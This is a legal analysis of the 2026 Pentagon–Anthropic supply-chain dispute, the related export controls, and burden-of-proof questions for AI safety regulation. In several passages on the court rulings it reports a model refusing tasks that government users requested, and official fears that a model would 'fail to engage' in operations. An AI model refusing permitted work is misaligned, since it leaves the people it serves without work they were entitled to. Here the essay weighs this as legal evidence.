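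The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

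On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Officials then acted quickly:

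- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- **March 2:** Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the four-page risk memorandum. He was also negotiating the contract with Amodei.
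- **March 3:** Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41.
- **March 4:** Anthropic received the notices. The same morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
- **March 5 or 6:** The department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

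Michael's memorandum made the technical claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On trust, he wrote that the risk had grown from a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat because of Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a report that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic put media reports in the record that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

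Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the February 27 orders before Judge Lin in San Francisco. It filed its section 4713 challenge in the D.C. Circuit, where Congress requires companies to bring such challenges directly and within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### Supplier risk and model danger

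A supply-chain finding concerns whether someone who makes or handles a product could cause it to fail, leak or misbehave for its buyer, whereas a finding that a model is unsafe concerns the harm it might do to other people, for example by helping a novice make a pathogen. Officials therefore look at a supplier's ownership, conduct and access to the product, but they need tests of what a model can do to assess its safety.

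Michael did not argue in his memorandum that Claude was too dangerous to release. Hegseth did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure when he met Amodei, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic, not the government, argued that a use of its model was unsafe.

The two kinds of finding can conflict. The Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse a task, whereas an agency worried about biological weapons would want it to refuse more often. A developer could satisfy a health regulator by training a model to reject questions about pathogens, and a military official could then treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk.

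The Anthropic rulings therefore offer little guidance on how a judge would review the forty-person study. They are more useful for understanding how judges treat a security forecast backed by little written evidence, a problem that could easily arise with an emergency order against a model.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company was the easiest issue, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. His lawyers argued that the announcement had no legal effect, but Lin held that contractors had every reason to treat a direct order from the Secretary as binding. An agency head who announces on social media that nobody may deal with a developer may therefore have taken final agency action, even if no formal order follows.

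The designation rested on section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 out of fear that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The provision requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as describing covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, because otherwise the Secretary could apply the label to any company he found difficult.

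The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk falls within the Pentagon's special expertise, so review must be "most deferential", the phrase used in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin found that the Pentagon's finding failed even with "maximum deference". Deference to a forecast could not expand the legal meaning of "adversary", and she saw no articulable reason to expect sabotage. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had at least described how its forecast might fail, but the Pentagon's record did not explain how Anthropic could reach into a military system.

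The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that Claude runs on Pentagon systems as a fixed model, which the company cannot see into, change or switch off. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use. The government then dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin observed that many technology suppliers could attempt something similar, which left the government's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason specific to the company.

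She also found failures of procedure and reasoning:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Section 3252 requires a written finding that no milder step is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress of the steps considered. Hegseth made the finding in standard wording, and his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon could have removed Claude from its systems through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's cooperation.
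- **The wrong official.** Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations had moved the task to his office, but nobody had amended the regulation. Lin refused to treat the mistake as harmless.
- **Signs of pretext.** Officials produced the factual case on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In *Biden v. Texas*, the Homeland Security Secretary had taken six weeks to reconsider. The justification also changed in court, and Michael was still pursuing a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

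Lin did not need a deference doctrine to rule on the procedural failures, because judges can check whether the right official signed an assessment without knowing anything about AI. A future AI agency that skips a required consultation will be vulnerable on the same ground, even if its science is sound.

Her constitutional rulings went further, holding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She cited Hegseth's complaint about its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and the decision to announce the punishment on social media before officials had made any findings. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin did not believe this, partly because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while receiving clearances and praise. On due process she followed *Hesai*,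 reasoning that Anthropic could have corrected the central misunderstanding about access to Claude if it had seen the memorandum beforehand, and that the government had identified no emergency that prevented this.

Lin decided to vacate the designation and also to issue a permanent injunction, because vacatur alone would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

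The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief from an outside group supporting the government in the Washington case. It objected that Lin had given too little weight to what the military must be able to demand of a supplier its operations depend on. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic an adversary. It is also a fair objection to relying on tests, because a model might refuse an unusual request that nobody thought to try beforehand. The majority in Washington gave that possibility much more weight than Lin did.

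### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its May brief, the Pentagon argued that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion and had not retaliated (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess him (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

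The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk to cover "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use. The definition does not use the word "adversary."

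Anthropic argued that "manipulate" requires a bad motive because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent and that Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. On his reading, this is manipulation, and the risk that it would occur was a "certainty". He added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

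The list of verbs gives each side some support. "Extract data" need not be malicious, which helps the majority. But every software company decides what its product will and will not do. If an open design choice counts as manipulation, the definition of supply-chain risk covers almost every supplier, dangerous or not. The Secretary's power would then depend on the Act's other conditions, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Courts are likely to review both deferentially.

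The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* gives the main reasons. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in the overseas operation. Because the company could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations.

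Lin had interpreted similar evidence in almost the opposite way. She described the usage policy as only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. The best-known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the government had also abandoned its claim about access after deployment in the Washington case. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

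The majority's inference is plausible, because training does shape refusals and a developer may not be able to predict all of them. It is less clear why the risk was specific to Anthropic. Other developers also train their models to refuse requests, and the Pentagon would be no better able to see what causes those refusals. Anthropic differed in that it would not sign a term promising otherwise. The majority treated its refusal to sign as evidence about how Claude might behave, while Lin treated it as a bargaining position.

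Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon promptly told it about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let it contest the decision. He found no retaliation because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, regardless of the company's views on AI policy.

Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a national security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly warned,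 on behalf of technology companies, of more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

### How much turned on deference

The majority said the two rulings can coexist because the statutes use different words. The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement.

| Question | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
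|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" | Statutory text |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the statute targets covert, hostile acts | No | Statutory text, though Henderson disagreed |
| Did the evidence show a risk? | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for fearing that Claude would fail | Text and deference |
| Were milder measures available? | Hegseth never properly considered them | Accepted Hegseth's finding | Mostly deference |
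| Was notice afterwards enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes | Mostly deference on urgency |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No | Reading of the evidence |

Each court, not the Pentagon, had the final word on what its statute meant, as *Loper Bright* requires. If the majority had applied section 3252, the word "adversary" would have been a serious obstacle for the government because, as Katsas acknowledged, it implies malicious or subversive conduct. If Lin had applied section 4713, the definition would have troubled her less, but she could still have relied on the lack of any analysis of alternatives, the changing justifications and the evidence about speech.

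The retaliation rulings are the hardest to reconcile, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts. The rulings may differ because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a threat to every company that traded with Anthropic, neither of which had much to do with whether a weapon system would work. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a contract dispute explains more easily. On that view, a court is more likely to accept a security reason for a narrow measure than for a sweeping one, even if officials were angry when they took both.

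The due process rulings also leave open how closely courts will examine a claim of urgency. *Hesai*, which the same court decided five weeks before the Anthropic case, requires notice before a designation unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. Section 4713 has its own exception for urgent cases, which Hegseth had invoked. Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that he had not met the conditions for it. The urgency is open to doubt, because Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude and Michael was still negotiating a contract the day after the determination. If judges accept an official's word that a matter is urgent, the exception could remove most of the protection in *Ralls* and *Hesai*.

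The comparison suggests that drafters of AI safety laws should name the specific danger they want to address. Under a statute that lets an official act on the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a model, the official would win most disputes, because nearly any fact could satisfy that standard. A judge could check the evidence against a definition that names the danger, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

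### Rehearing and appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as pending in mid-November. Rehearing requires the agreement of a majority of the court's active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that a majority probably will agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, though the sharp disagreement with Lin on retaliation also makes this case a natural candidate for rehearing. A decision to rehear would not by itself suspend the designation.

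The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that her permanent injunction stood and that nothing further had happened in the California case.

For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other, so contractors still cannot use Claude in Pentagon work. Its victory in California does protect its business with other agencies and with contractors' commercial operations.

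### Findings that largely escape review

Congress sometimes limits review of security findings directly. Section 3252 bars any federal court from reviewing an action "under such authority" when the Pentagon has restricted disclosure of its reasons. A Lawfare analysis argued that the bar might cover only the decision to restrict disclosure, and that Anthropic had other ways around it. The bar did not stop Lin from reviewing the case, and the government had filed its whole record on the public docket.

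The exemption for export controls is much broader, and it applied to the June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department imposed that restriction through an "is informed" letter. Its regulations also allow officials to give this kind of notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) described the government as having classified Fable as a dangerous munition. That is legally incorrect, because munitions appear on a separate list that the State Department keeps under another statute.

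The restriction applied to foreign users in the United States as well as abroad. Commerce has long treated the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer in San Francisco therefore had to be covered by a licence, just as a customer in Paris did. Since the letter did not cover American users, the government could argue in court that it had not caused their loss of access.

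Congress has kept export controls outside the APA since at least 1979, on the reasoning that officials may need to act quickly and secretly in foreign affairs. Section 4821 of Title 50 continues the exemption under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For a developer, its main effects are:

- The developer cannot ask a court to set the restriction aside as arbitrary or unsupported by substantial evidence. *State Farm* and most of the law on technical findings drop out.
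- Commerce need not consult the public before it acts, or explain itself as the APA would require.
- The developer cannot use section 705 of the APA to ask for a stay, though it can still seek an injunction on any claim that survives.

A developer could therefore prove that Commerce misread every test and still lose. Its surviving claims are narrower.

**Constitutional claims** are the strongest. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed because he was gay could not challenge the decision under the APA. It let his constitutional claims proceed, holding that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to bar them. Section 4821 mentions the APA but not the Constitution. A developer could argue that officials had punished it for its speech, as Lin found in the Pentagon dispute, or had denied it a fair chance to respond.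 Courts may also consider more evidence on these claims, since Lin held that review of constitutional claims is not confined to the administrative record.

A due process claim over the June letter would depend on how urgent the threat was. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no written account of the evidence. The government would argue that a working jailbreak for cyberattacks left no time for an exchange of letters. If the flaws were minor and already known, as Anthropic maintained, that argument would be much weaker. The company would also need to show that it had lost something the Fifth Amendment protects, and courts have traditionally held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

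There is some precedent for a free-speech claim against export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. Published source code is also easier to describe as speech than paid access to a model that generates answers.

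**Claims that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers** also survive, but the test is hard to meet. The closest precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had placed a Chinese textile company on a trade blacklist over allegations of forced labour, and the company argued that the statute did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit held that section 4821 ruled out an APA claim, so the company had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court found that it was unlikely to do so.

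Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, faces the same difficulty. The Harvard Law Review's argument that prompting a model from abroad is not an export might well persuade a judge who had to find the statute's best reading. But under *Changji Esquel* the judge would ask whether the opposite reading is plainly impossible, and few lawyers would say it is.

A developer that ignored the letter could argue, if prosecuted, that no export had taken place, and the trial judge would have to decide what the law covered. But wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals, so no sensible company would choose this route to test a legal theory. Asking Commerce to reconsider is safer.

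Even a good claim may fail because of timing. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after it imposed them, and courts usually dismiss a case when nothing remains to be decided. They make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties. Eighteen days is certainly short, but Legion would also have to show that it could reasonably expect to lose access again. The government would answer that a second letter would depend on a different model and a different weakness. If judges accepted that answer each time, Commerce could restrict one model after another for a few weeks without a court ever ruling on whether it had the power to do so.

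## Who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous

The evidence about a frontier model's safety is often inconclusive, as it was in the virology trial. When it is, the side with the burden of proof loses, so a statute that assigns the burden can determine the outcome of some disputes before the model is tested.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make a claim worth considering. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. In the biological-weapon case, the agency might meet a burden of production by submitting the forty-person study. The developer would then have to answer it or risk losing, but the agency would still have to convince the decision-maker if it also had the burden of persuasion.

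The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. In a few civil matters, such as deportation, courts require clear and convincing evidence, which is a considerably higher standard. Criminal trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Before the agency and then in court

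In formal agency hearings, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise (section 556(d), *Administrative Procedure Act*, National Archives). The agency is the proponent when it seeks an order to stop a release, but the developer is the proponent when it needs a licence before it can release a model. Congress can therefore move the burden to the developer by requiring licences.

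In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that section 556(d) assigns the burden of persuasion. A coal miner had claimed benefits for black lung disease, and a widow had claimed that a work injury contributed to her husband's death from cancer. Labor Department judges found the evidence on each side equally convincing and awarded benefits in both cases, because the department's "true doubt" rule required them to decide ties for the claimant. The Court found the rule unlawful. It reasoned that lawyers understood "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion by 1946, when Congress passed the APA, so a claimant must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

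A safety agency might want a similar rule that favors public safety when the evidence is evenly balanced. In a hearing under section 556(d), it would need a statute that allowed this. The justices did not decide whether the Labor Department could have changed the burden of proof by regulation, because the regulation it cited was too vague to do so. An AI agency that relied only on its own regulation would invite a lawsuit over whether a regulation is enough.

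The standard of proof in these hearings comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981). The SEC found that a mutual fund manager had committed fraud and permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Court held, 7 to 2, that section 556(d) requires only a preponderance of the evidence. A court would probably also reject a developer's argument that a halt costing it hundreds of millions of dollars requires stronger proof.

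Justice Brennan also explained in *Steadman* why "substantial evidence" means something different for an agency than for a reviewing court. The agency must weigh the evidence and may act only if its case is more likely right than wrong, while the court may not reweigh the evidence and asks only whether the agency's conclusion was reasonable.

Suppose the statute behind the biological-weapon order puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires a formal hearing. The agency finds that the model would probably help a novice make a pathogen. The developer sues, and the judge reads the same evidence and thinks the model is only 40% likely to do so. She must still uphold the finding if a reasonable official could have put the figure above 50%, so the burden of proof that helped the developer at the hearing no longer protects it in court.

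Section 556(d) applies only where Congress requires the agency to decide on the record after a trial-like hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. It usually does not cover an order that an agency sends by letter, so the agency has no fixed burden of proof unless the AI statute creates one. Without one, the judge would ask only whether the decision was arbitrary. The export control statute excludes section 556, so the Commerce Department had no burden of proof under the APA when it sent the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

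### When the applicant must prove safety

American law makes drug companies prove that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress imposed this requirement in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug works. The FDA's rule for hearings, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof*, puts the burden of proof on whoever contends that the product is safe or effective. The company still has that burden if the FDA later tries to withdraw its approval.

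Withdrawing an approval is a little harder for the FDA than refusing one. In *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980), a dispute over a growth hormone for cattle, the D.C. Circuit expected the FDA to first present new evidence that raised a serious question about safety. The manufacturer then had to prove that the product was safe. Under a similar AI law, an agency would need new evidence, such as a documented attack that used the model, to withdraw a model's approval. Greater caution among officials would not be enough. Once the agency had presented such evidence, the developer would have to show that the model was still safe enough.

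The FDA weighs risks against benefits, so it can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects. An AI regulator could similarly weigh, for example, a model's value to network defenders against its value to attackers.

For nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* rule puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order", unless the official in charge of the hearing decides otherwise. The applicant's evidence must support a finding of "reasonable assurance" on each safety question. For example, then-Judge Ginsburg wrote in a 1985 opinion that before granting a reactor an operating licence, the Commission must find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency.

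The licence renewal for Oyster Creek, a reactor in New Jersey, shows what an applicant has to prove. The plant opened in 1969 with a forty-year licence, and the steel shell around the reactor had corroded. Local groups argued that the operator, AmerGen, planned to measure the shell too rarely. After a two-day hearing, the NRC's licensing board (2007) found that the planned ultrasonic measurements and the rest of AmerGen's maintenance programme together gave reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety margin. The Commission upheld the decision and declined to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence or any other percentage. A federal appeals court then ruled against the local groups.

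AmerGen had to show that it would notice a problem with the shell in time, not that the shell would stop corroding. Similarly, a developer could show that it monitors dangerous requests and can block a new jailbreak within hours, rather than prove that no jailbreak exists. This argument would not help a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot monitor copies on other people's computers.

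A licensing system can also require more proof as a project advances. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let regulators permit construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit on a provisional finding of safety. The company still had to meet the full standard before operating it. An AI statute could likewise require a modest showing of safety before a large training run and a fuller one before release. The developer would risk spending heavily on a model it could never sell.

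### When the agency must prove danger

Most products reach the market without a licence, and an agency that wants to restrict one must justify the restriction. The leading case concerns benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of deaths came mostly from workers exposed to much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA followed its general policy that, when nobody had shown a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, it would set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

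An industry witness calculated that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA would not rely on this estimate and pointed to a study that found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers over 25 years, though at higher exposures. OSHA never made its own finding on how serious the risk was at 10 parts per million.

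The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk to health. Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe, but it had not done so in the statute on workplace safety. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. He added that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant, and act to reduce it.

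Stevens added that this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", so OSHA did not need to calculate the exact probability of harm or reach scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and err on the side of protecting workers too much. It could also set an exposure limit and require medical checks for workers exposed to levels below it, to find out whether the limit was low enough.

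OSHA might have won if it had made the required finding. The industry witness's own upper figure is equivalent to about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career, which is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA had first ordered the limit of 1 part per million in 1978. It adopted the limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the danger, so workers waited nine years for the protection.

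Only three justices fully endorsed the passage about the burden of proof. Justice Powell joined most of the opinion but not that part. He thought that OSHA could rely on expert opinion if nobody could calculate a risk reliably, though he agreed that it had failed to prove its case. He also wanted OSHA to show that the costs bore a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic choice about lives and money to the Labor Secretary. Later courts have nevertheless required OSHA to find a significant risk.

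Under an AI statute similar to the one in the benzene decision, an agency would have to show what a particular model's weaknesses let people do and why that matters. It could not treat every frontier model as dangerous, and restrict them all until developers prove otherwise, just because nobody can yet prove that a model resists every jailbreak. OSHA reasoned in almost the same way about chemicals, and Stevens rejected the argument because it would have given the agency enormous power over industry without a clear mandate from Congress.

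Four years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had given regulators more freedom in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the EPA act if emissions from a fuel additive "will endanger" public health, and the agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. According to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a panel of the court first overturned the order as arbitrary. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the order 5 to 4.

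Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright disagreed, reasoning that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits, so a regulator with the power to act against danger can act before harm occurs. He also held that danger doesn't require a fixed probability of harm, because it depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A small chance of a great harm can therefore endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one.

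Wright explained why the EPA could not wait for proof. People had lived with lead emissions at then-current levels for only 15 to 20 years, and the effects might take a lifetime to appear. Nobody could find a comparison group that had not breathed lead, and researchers could not ethically poison volunteers. The EPA therefore combined studies of animals, populations and volunteers in controlled conditions. Wright accepted conclusions from incomplete data, but he said that the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

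Regulators of biological risk face some of the same obstacles. Researchers cannot ethically let novices make a real pathogen, and a successful attack would prove the danger only after people had died. Researchers can instead test written answers, individual laboratory steps and work with harmless substitutes for dangerous viruses. Under *Ethyl*, an agency could combine these results into a judgment about risk if it explained how they fit together.

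An agency can also use *Ethyl* to answer the argument that a model adds little to what people can already find. Lead reaches the body from food, water, paint and air, and the company argued that the EPA had to consider the lead from petrol on its own. Wright replied that 30 micrograms of lead in a person's blood from the air might be harmless, but another 30 from food would bring the total to a dangerous level. An AI agency could likewise consider the help a novice gets from a model together with what they get from search engines and other tools. The agency's argument is weaker if several other models give the same help, because stopping one model would change little.

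*Ethyl* and the benzene decision can be reconciled, because the EPA had found a significant risk from lead and OSHA had made no such finding about benzene. The EPA phased lead out gradually, whereas a halt to a model's release takes effect at once. Wright pointed out that another part of the Clean Air Act applied only to pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health and therefore required proof of actual harm. Drafters of an AI statute face the same choice of words, since a power to stop a model that "endangers" the public would let officials act on less evidence than a power to stop one that "causes" harm.

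### A model with a 30% chance of being dangerous

Suppose everyone in the biological-weapon case agrees that, on the evidence, there is a 30% chance that the model would give a novice decisive help with a pathogen. The outcome then depends on what the statute requires.

| Who must show what | Result at a 30% chance of danger |
|---|---|
| The agency must prove danger by a preponderance | The developer may release the model |
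| The developer must prove safety by a preponderance | The developer may release the model, because it is 70% likely to be safe |
| The developer must give near-certain assurance of safety, say 95% | The agency may stop the release |
| The agency must find a significant risk, and a court reviews the finding for reasonableness | The court probably upholds an order to stop the release |

Moving the burden from the agency to the developer changes nothing in the first two rows. Under a preponderance standard, the burden decides the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced or neither side has any. The standard of proof and what must be proved matter more here. A promise to make developers prove safety therefore means little unless it specifies how strong the proof must be.

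In the last row, the agency has to prove a risk of harm rather than harm itself. A 30% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon is far greater than the one-in-a-thousand chance that Stevens thought a reasonable person could consider significant. Under the benzene decision, the agency would still have to show that the risk probably exists, which is easy here because everyone accepts the 30% figure. In a real case, officials might take the figure from a survey of a few experts, which the developer would challenge.

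A simple calculation shows how likely danger should be before a halt is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of wrongly halting a safe model and *L* the harm that halting a dangerous one would avoid. If the agency halts the release, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it allows the release, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The two are equal when:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

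If a wrongful halt costs $100 million and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, halting and allowing the release have the same expected loss when the probability that the model is dangerous is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. At a probability of 30%, allowing the release has an expected loss of $300 million and halting it only $70 million, so the agency should halt. At the break-even point, ten of every eleven halted models would be safe, and those ten wrongful halts would cost $1 billion, the same as the harm from the one dangerous model.

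Under the formula, requiring the agency to prove danger by a preponderance of the evidence makes sense if a wrongful halt and a wrongful release are equally bad. Requiring 95% assurance of safety makes sense if a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful halt. For $1 trillion of harm, the break-even probability of danger falls to about 0.01%, and an agency could justify halting almost any model. The result therefore depends heavily on *L*, the hardest number to estimate.

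The formula leaves out several things that an agency or judge should consider:

- **Milder measures.** The agency might avoid most of the harm by requiring stricter filters or limiting access to known customers, at a fraction of the cost of a halt.
- **The value of waiting.** An agency can lift a halt after further tests, but nobody can recall published weights. This favours a short halt even when a permanent one would not be worthwhile.
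- **Other models.** If a rival already offers the same dangerous help, halting one model avoids much less harm.
- **Lost benefits.** The formula assumes that halting a dangerous model costs nothing, but such a model might also help doctors or defend computer networks.
- **Who pays.** The developer and its customers bear the cost of a wrongful halt, while strangers bear most of the harm from a wrongful release.
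- **Errors in the estimate.** Officials may be badly wrong about *p*, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or understate it.

A court would not normally apply the formula itself. If the statute requires proof that a model is probably dangerous, a persuasive calculation that sets the threshold at 9% will not justify the order. Of the American cases, *Ethyl* comes closest to the formula, since it lets an agency act on a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe.

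### Suspending an order while the case continues

A developer often cares more about the months before judgment than about the judgment itself, because if a court takes a year to decide, the model may be out of date by the time the developer wins. Even a developer that had no burden of proof before the agency must persuade the court to suspend the order while the case is pending.

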